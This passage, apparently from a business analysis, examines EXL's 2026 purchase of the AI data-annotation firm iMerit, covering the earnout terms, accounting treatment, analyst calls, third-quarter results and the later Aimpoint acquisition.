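A profit target discourages sales at a loss but also encourages cuts to spending that protects future business. iMerit could save money by giving fewer of its experts' rankings a second review, and the lab might not notice the drop in quality until months later, when its model began to repeat the errors. iMerit could also delay improvements to its Ango software or stop training new annotators. Two years is long enough for some of this damage to show, but cuts in the last few months would mostly hurt EXL after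 the sellers had collected their money.

Integration may be the harder problem. EXL promised in its announcement to connect Ango to three EXL software platforms, EXLerate.ai, EXLdata.ai and EXLdecision.ai. The engineers who do that work will have less time to build features for iMerit's clients. Sharing revenue could also cause problems. For example, if an insurer pays EXL $1 million to test a claims model, iMerit's physicians might do $400,000 of the work. If EXL then counts the whole fee as revenue of its insurance business, iMerit's managers will have little reason to lend their best people. The agreement can solve this by crediting iMerit with a fair share, but EXL has not said whether it does.

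The two-year limit also gives managers who want to meet a revenue target by 2028 a reason to pursue labs over banks. A lab can place a large order within weeks, while a bank may take a year to find a budget for testing AI models and another to expand the work. But EXL argued for the purchase mainly by saying that iMerit's methods would help insurers, banks and hospitals. The earnout may push iMerit away from these customers unless it rewards that work separately.

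EXL also has an incentive to hold down iMerit's results. It can lower iMerit's reported profit by charging it for head-office services, or its revenue by giving a shared project to another unit. EXL might do either for ordinary business reasons, but the sellers would still lose money. Sellers therefore usually ask for access to the accounts or a promise that the buyer will run the business in a certain way. Buyers resist because they want to be free to run the business as they choose.

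EXL's managers told analysts that the earnout would align incentives and support integration, according to Quartr. If iMerit's leaders are among those who stand to be paid, the earnout gives them a reason to keep the business growing while EXL learns how it works. It may also encourage them to share people and software, depending on how joint work counts toward the earnout.

### How often sellers collect

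The sellers may not receive the full $140 million earnout. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a deal closes, reported in a 2023 study that buyers outside the life sciences had paid about 21 cents per dollar of possible earnout. At that rate, EXL would pay about $29 million of the earnout, bringing the total price to $199 million, or 3.4 times iMerit's revenue.

The 21-cent average is a good reason to treat $310 million as the maximum rather than the expected price, but it is a poor forecast for any single deal. It can include some sellers who received everything and many who received nothing, and it reflects how ambitious the targets were as well as how the businesses performed. If the $140 million includes retention payments, those may also be easier to earn.

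Earnouts also end up in court. Travis Laster, a judge in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, wrote in a 2009 ruling that an earnout often turns a disagreement about price into a later lawsuit about the outcome. One of the best-known cases, *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq*, involved terms much like EXL's. The defence company QinetiQ bought Cyveillance, a cyber-intelligence business, for $40 million upfront and up to $40 million more if Cyveillance's revenue reached a target. Revenue fell short, and QinetiQ paid nothing further.

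The sellers argued that QinetiQ's decisions had held Cyveillance back. But the contract only barred QinetiQ from acting with the intent of reducing the earnout, and QinetiQ had rejected broader limits during negotiations. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the sellers in 2015. They needed to show that QinetiQ had acted at least partly to avoid the payment, not just that its decisions had made the target harder to reach.

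iMerit's sellers therefore depend heavily on the exact wording of their contract. If it protects them only against deliberate sabotage, EXL can reorganise iMerit more or less as it likes. If it requires EXL to keep iMerit separate or maintain its spending, the sellers have a stronger claim, but EXL would find integration slower.

### What EXL told analysts about growth and profit

On a call with analysts at noon on 24 June, EXL's managers said that iMerit would speed up EXL's growth without much effect on near-term profit, according to Quartr. They expected the gains to come from extra sales, above all in healthcare and other regulated industries, and they stressed iMerit's relationships with the leading labs. The announcement that day did not name any of those labs or say how much of iMerit's revenue came from the largest one. That is a serious omission for a supplier to this market, because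 an acquirer's risk depends heavily on whether the supplier's largest client provides 10% of revenue or 50%.

The iMerit revenue that ExlService (2026) forecast in July would add about one and a half percentage points to EXL's growth over its 2025 total. After the first anniversary of the closing, iMerit will raise EXL's growth rate only if it grows faster than the rest of the company. If iMerit made up 3% of revenue and grew 30% a year while the rest grew 14%, it would add about half a percentage point to EXL's growth rate.

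The July forecast was consistent with the promise about profit. On the July call, EXL said iMerit would reduce its 2026 adjusted earnings per share by one cent, out of a forecast of $2.25 to $2.29. With about 153 million shares, that is roughly $1.5 million over five months.

That allows a rough estimate of iMerit's own profit. The interest costs in ExlService's *Form 10-Q* (2026) suggest that EXL pays a little over 5% a year on its debt. At that rate, interest on $170 million comes to about $3 million after tax over five months. If the purchase reduces EXL's profit by $1.5 million, iMerit must be contributing about $1.5 million before that interest, or 5% of its expected revenue. EXL rounds its forecast to the nearest cent, so the true figure could be from 2% to 7%, and integration costs may be lowering it. EXL's own adjusted profit after tax was about 15% of revenue in the second quarter.

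On that estimate, iMerit earns less than $4 million a year, and the upfront payment was more than 40 times its annual profit. EXL's shares then traded at about 12 times the adjusted earnings it forecast. Paying that much for iMerit makes sense only if it grows quickly, becomes much more profitable or helps EXL win other work, so making a large part of the payment depend on results was sensible.

In July, Maggie Nolan of William Blair listed the acquisition among the "moving parts" and asked whether EXL still meant to improve its margins or would put growth first. EXL's finance chief, Maurizio Nicolelli, replied that the adjusted operating margin for 2026 would be similar to that of 2025. He said it would be lower in the second half than in the first because of spending on sales and AI capabilities.

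### How the shares reacted

EXL's share price barely moved in the days around the announcement. It closed at $25.93 on 18 June, and Simply Wall St's *ExlService Holdings (EXLS) Buys iMerit To Expand Its Enterprise AI Reach* (2026), published on 27 June, listed it at $26.0. The shares had fallen 6.9% on 18 June, before EXL had signed or announced the deal, and by 27 June they were down 36.9% since the start of the year. *ExlService Holdings* (2026), from the German financial site Finanzen.net, reports that they were at their lowest level of the year in early summer.

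EXL's share price could have risen and fallen between the two dates, which are a week apart, and the deal was too small to have a clear effect on either price. The upfront payment equalled about 4% of EXL's market value. Even if investors had concluded that EXL was overpaying by $50 million, that would have justified a fall of only about 33 cents a share, much less than the shares had lost on 18 June.

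Analysts' published price targets are also a poor guide to what they thought of the purchase. The nine analysts counted by Stock Analysis rated EXL a "buy" on average, with a mean target of $41.75, but those figures predate the announcement and show only that analysts already thought the shares were far too cheap. After the announcement, Simply Wall St said the purchase could lead to longer client relationships but warned that integration costs and expensive staff could reduce profit. On the July call, analysts asked much more about the growth of EXL's existing business than about iMerit.

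## From closing to December 2026: what happened after the purchase

On 28 July 2026, three days before it completed the purchase of iMerit, EXL raised its revenue forecast for the year by about $88 million at the midpoint, to between $2.39 billion and $2.415 billion. It expected iMerit to contribute $28 million to $32 million, roughly a third of the increase, and its existing business to contribute the rest. EXL expected organic growth, which excludes revenue from acquisitions, of 13% to 14% instead of 10% to 12%.

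The iMerit forecast averages $5.6 million to $6.4 million a month over the last five months of the year, compared with about $4.9 million a month in the year to March. EXL therefore expected iMerit's business to pick up moderately from the first day.

EXL expected iMerit to reduce its adjusted earnings per share for 2026 by one cent, but that figure leaves out much of the cost of the purchase. EXL's adjusted earnings exclude lawyers' and bankers' fees, the cost of integrating an acquired company, and the gradual write-off of assets such as client relationships. EXL spent $1.9 million on such costs for iMerit in the second quarter alone, before the deal closed.

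### The closing and Basu's new post

EXL completed the purchase on Friday 31 July and announced it the following Monday. EXL's third quarter therefore includes two months of iMerit's revenue, August and September.

iMerit's founder, Radha Basu, became an executive vice president of EXL with the title "Head of iMerit", and EXL gave her a seat on its executive committee. The title suggests that EXL meant to keep iMerit as a recognisable unit, at least at first, instead of dividing its staff among the units that serve insurers, banks and hospitals. A separate unit also makes it easier to work out whether iMerit has met its earnout targets.

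The committee seat gives Basu a voice when iMerit's needs conflict with EXL's, for example over how the Ango engineers spend their time. As a founder, she probably also has a share in the earnout, which would give her a personal interest in some of these decisions. EXL did not discuss this in its announcement.

### A larger credit facility

In August EXL raised the limit on its credit facility, an agreement that lets it borrow and repay as needed, from $600 million to $1 billion. It had $381 million of borrowings at the end of June, according to its second-quarter filing. If EXL had borrowed the whole upfront payment, it would have had about $49 million left to draw under the old limit, compared with about $449 million under the new one. It might still have to pay iMerit's sellers up to $140 million more.

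EXL probably needed a new agreement in any case, because in its June accounts it listed all its borrowings as due within a year. At the end of 2025, nearly all of them had been due later. EXL held $284 million in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid for part of iMerit without borrowing.

The purchase did not strain EXL's finances. In June, its debt exceeded its cash and investments by $97 million. Adding $170 million brings the gap to $267 million, about two quarters of EXL's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. On the July call with analysts, EXL's chief executive, Rohit Kapoor, called the balance sheet "under-levered" and said it left room for share buybacks and further acquisitions. The finance chief, Maurizio Nicolelli, expected buybacks to continue more slowly in the second half.

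### How a buyer books a purchase like this

American accounting rules require a buyer to value each thing it has acquired and what it has promised to pay later. EXL's own valuations should appear in the notes to its third-quarter accounts, the first to include iMerit. The example below shows the method, but every number in it except the $170 million is invented. It assumes that $40 million of the later payments goes only to people who stay at iMerit for two years, and that the other $100 million depends only on targets. It ignores deferred tax.

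| Item | Amount | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $170 million | Nothing further |
| Fair value of the earnout | $36 million | EXL revalues it every quarter, and changes affect profit |
| Recorded price | $206 million | |
| Less cash, unpaid client bills and equipment, minus debts | $16 million | EXL uses these up in the ordinary course |
| Less client relationships, software and brand | $70 million | EXL writes them off over, say, seven years, at $10 million a year |
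| Goodwill | $120 million | It stays on the books unless iMerit loses value |
| Payments for staying (not part of the price) | $40 million | EXL charges them as pay, at $20 million a year |

Fair value is an estimate of what the promise is worth today. EXL expects to pay 40% of the $100 million on average and discounts that amount slightly because the money is due later. Goodwill is the part of the price that the identifiable assets do not account for. It includes the workforce, because accounting rules do not let a buyer list trained staff as a separate asset. Much of what EXL wanted from iMerit, its experienced annotators and their managers, would therefore count as goodwill.

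Before the deal, EXL had $419 million of goodwill and $30 million of other intangible assets, such as software and client relationships from earlier purchases. In this example, goodwill would rise by 29% and other intangible assets would more than triple.

The last row of the table covers money that a person forfeits by leaving. Under the rules, this money counts as pay for work done after the sale, even if the recipient also sold shares in the company. For example, $5 million paid to a former shareholder when iMerit meets a target is payment for her shares if she gets it whether or not she still works there, but pay for two more years of work if she must stay until July 2028 to get it. The $140 million probably includes both kinds of payment.

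EXL would add the value of an earnout to the purchase price, most of which would never be counted as an operating cost, but it would have to deduct retention payments from profit as employees earn them. At $20 million a year, these payments would far exceed iMerit's own profit, which is probably less than $4 million a year.

EXL forecast a one-cent loss, but five months of the payments in the example would cost about $8 million, or roughly four cents a share after tax. So either EXL has promised much less than $40 million to people who stay, or it excludes such payments from adjusted earnings. Its published list of exclusions includes integration expenses but does not specifically mention cash paid to keep staff.

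Earnouts also affect profit after the purchase. EXL must record a loss if iMerit does well, because it is then likely to owe the sellers more, and a gain if iMerit disappoints. EXL took a $3 million charge of this kind in the second quarter of 2026, which must have concerned an earlier acquisition because it did not yet own iMerit. It excludes these gains and losses from adjusted earnings too. EXL's initial values for iMerit are also provisional, since a buyer has up to a year after closing to correct them.

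### The third quarter, with and without iMerit

EXL published its third-quarter results on 27 October. Revenue rose 19.7% to $634 million, and data and AI-led revenue rose 36%, according to FinancialContent's *EXL (NASDAQ:EXLS) delivers strong Q3 2026 numbers, full-year outlook slightly exceeds expectations* (2026). Kapoor said data and AI-led revenue grew 31% organically. He did not give iMerit's revenue in his statement on the results, but there are two ways to estimate it.

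The simpler calculation uses the July forecast. At $5.6 million to $6.4 million a month, two months come to $11.2 million to $12.8 million. This is only what EXL expected, so it can't show whether iMerit did better or worse.

The other uses the gap between Kapoor's two growth rates. EXL (2025) reported third-quarter 2025 revenue of $529.6 million. According to Quartr's *Exlservice (EXLS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026), data and AI-led work made up 56.4% of it, which comes to about $299 million. The rates, 36% and 31%, differ by five percentage points, and 5% of $299 million is about $15 million. Both rates are rounded, so the true gap could be four to six points, or $12 million to $18 million. ITI Data, EXL's previous acquisition, was already in the 2025 figure, so iMerit probably accounts for the whole gap.

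| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Reported growth | Growth without iMerit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $529.6 million | $634.0 million | 19.7% | 16% to 18% (estimate) |
| Data and AI-led revenue | $299 million | $406 million (calculated) | 36% | 31% |
| Digital operations revenue | $231 million | $228 million (calculated) | About −1% | About −1% |

The two estimates overlap only between $12 million and $12.8 million, near the top of EXL's forecast, so iMerit may have beaten it. At $15 million for two months, iMerit's revenue would be running at $90 million a year, about 50% above the $59 million it had before the sale. That would help the sellers, whose later payments depend partly on revenue. But the figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether iMerit beat the forecast, and labs order in batches, so a busy two months could be followed by a slow period. The estimate could also shift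 by about $1 million if EXL measured organic growth at constant exchange rates, as it did in its July forecast.

By either estimate, EXL's existing business produced most of the growth. Total revenue rose by $104 million from a year earlier, and iMerit contributed between $11 million and $18 million of that. Excluding iMerit, revenue still grew faster than in the second quarter, when it rose 15.6%.

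Growth in EXL's data and AI-led revenue rose from 30% in the second quarter to 36% in the third, but nearly all of that increase came from buying iMerit. Organic growth rose only from 30% to 31%, and even the 31% includes some revenue that EXL moved from digital operations when it added AI to existing contracts.

Kapoor also said that every segment had grown by more than 15% organically. One of them, banking, capital markets and diversified industries, includes most of iMerit's revenue and had grown by only about 11% in the second quarter. Its growth rate therefore rose by at least four percentage points without iMerit, which is better evidence of demand for EXL's ordinary services than the 36% is.

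Adjusted earnings per share rose 29% to $0.62. EXL's adjusted operating margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 18%, and iMerit can account for only a small part of that drop. Even if iMerit had made no profit on $15 million of revenue, it would have lowered the margin by less than half a percentage point. The drop more likely came from the spending on sales staff and AI that Nicolelli had warned of in July.

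### The new forecast and the share price

EXL raised its forecast for the year again. FinancialContent reports a revenue midpoint of $2.44 billion, while Trader-Zeitung's *KI-Sparte zündet* (2026), a German article on the results, gives the same figure as the top of the range. Both can be right after rounding, because FinancialContent's 1.4% increase on the July midpoint gives about $2.436 billion. The new midpoint for adjusted earnings per share is $2.35, eight cents higher than in July. That increase is several times the one cent EXL had set aside for iMerit.

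Subtracting revenue for the first nine months from $2.436 billion leaves about $637 million for the fourth quarter, 17% more than a year earlier. If iMerit's revenue matches EXL's July forecast, it will contribute $17 million to $19 million in its first full quarter as part of EXL. EXL's existing business would then grow by about 14% from a year earlier, with revenue roughly the same as in the third quarter. The forecast may be cautious, because the July forecast also implied a slowdown and third-quarter revenue was almost $20 million more than analysts expected.

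Investors had become much more optimistic about EXL by then. FinancialContent put EXL's market value at $6.33 billion on the day of the third-quarter results, compared with about $3.9 billion just before the company signed the iMerit deal. FinancialContent published its article 15 minutes after the market closed, so almost all of the rise came before investors could react to the results.

iMerit can't account for much of it. The increase of $2.4 billion is about 14 times the upfront payment, and EXL had raised its forecast for organic growth in the meantime. The purchase may have helped persuade some investors that AI would bring EXL more work than it took away, but the faster growth of the existing business was a stronger reason to think so.

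### Aimpoint Digital

In early November EXL announced its next acquisition, the data and AI consulting firm Aimpoint Digital. Odisha Diary's *EXL acquires data and AI consulting market leader Aimpoint Digital* (2026) describes the purchase as adding "forward-deployed" AI engineering, which usually means that engineers work inside a client's business and build systems alongside its staff. Aimpoint also brings expertise in software from Anthropic, Databricks and Snowflake. Companies use Databricks and Snowflake to store and analyse data.

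In the second quarter, EXL joined Anthropic's partner network and reached higher partner levels with Databricks and Snowflake. Aimpoint gives EXL more people who can turn those partnerships into paid work.

iMerit had taken EXL towards the companies that build models. Aimpoint takes it back towards the companies that use them, where Kapoor had predicted in July that a larger share of AI spending would go. The two businesses could work together. If Aimpoint's engineers installed a model to check a hospital's bills, iMerit's specialists could write the scoring guide and test the answers. They will also compete for the time of EXL's managers and sales staff.

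Aimpoint will also make iMerit's progress harder to follow. In the third quarter, the gap between EXL's reported and organic growth came from iMerit alone. Once EXL's results include Aimpoint, the gap will reflect both companies, and outsiders can no longer use it to estimate iMerit's revenue unless EXL reports the two separately.

### Evidence on integration

In its statement on the closing, EXL promised an "end-to-end AI platform" that would help companies move from trials to everyday use. It named no joint product or shared client, and it did not say what it and iMerit would sell together that they had not sold separately in July. It also gave no date for the connection it had promised in June between Ango and its own software.

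EXL's newer products are only indirect evidence. *EXL transforms client workflows with the integration of agentic AI* (IT Business Net, October 2026) concerns insurance and healthcare, where iMerit's methods should be most useful. Agentic AI means models that carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. But EXL was already selling such systems before it owned iMerit, including one Kapoor described on the July call, which EXL had built to deal with a large American health insurer's customers. A new agentic product therefore doesn't in itself show that iMerit had any part in it. A product that relies on Ango or on scoring guides written by iMerit's experts would be better evidence.

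Kapoor's example also points to a difficulty in selling the two companies' services together. He said the health insurer had compared EXL's system with one from a leading cloud company, and EXL's did better on every measure. The result was credible because the insurer ran the comparison itself. iMerit, which tests AI models, now belongs to EXL, and an insurer may not want it to grade a system that EXL built. iMerit's testing could be easier to sell to clients that bought their models elsewhere, unless the client sets the standard and checks a sample of the results itself.

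The third-quarter figures make it unlikely that iMerit lost a lab customer providing 30% of its revenue when the deal closed, unless other customers quickly made up for the loss. If such a customer had stopped all work that day, iMerit's revenue for the next two months would have been about $8.4 million instead of $12 million, based on the midpoint of EXL's forecast. That would have added less than three percentage points to the growth of EXL's data and AI-led revenue, but iMerit added at least four.

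Two months is a short test, though, because orders that labs placed in June or July could have kept iMerit busy through September. A lab uneasy about the new owner could have given its next contract to another supplier, perhaps without anyone outside the two companies noticing. Google's and OpenAI's retreat from Scale AI became public within days of Meta's investment, but they were very large customers leaving a well-known supplier.

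The clearest change for iMerit's staff is that their chief executive now sits on EXL's executive committee. In its August statement, EXL announced no job cuts, transfers or pay changes, and it did not discuss Scholars' terms of work. It gave its workforce as about 68,000, the same as before the closing, so the figure probably excludes iMerit's 5,000 to 6,600 employees.

Those employees would add between 7% and 10% to EXL's workforce, but iMerit adds only about 3% to EXL's revenue. iMerit's revenue per employee was roughly $9,000 to $12,000 in the year to March, compared with about $34,000 at EXL, and some of iMerit's revenue came from work by Scholars, who are not on its payroll. Much of the difference comes from the low hourly price of annotation. EXL could narrow the gap by moving annotators to work that clients pay more for, as iMerit had already been doing with its graduates, or by having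 software do more of the labelling and employing fewer people.

iMerit's employees may first notice the new owner through their pay. EXL gives annual pay rises worldwide on 1 April, and Nicolelli told analysts that these rises lower the company's gross margin every spring. If iMerit's staff join that cycle, their first rise under EXL will come in April 2027, when the sellers' later payments will still depend partly on iMerit's profit.
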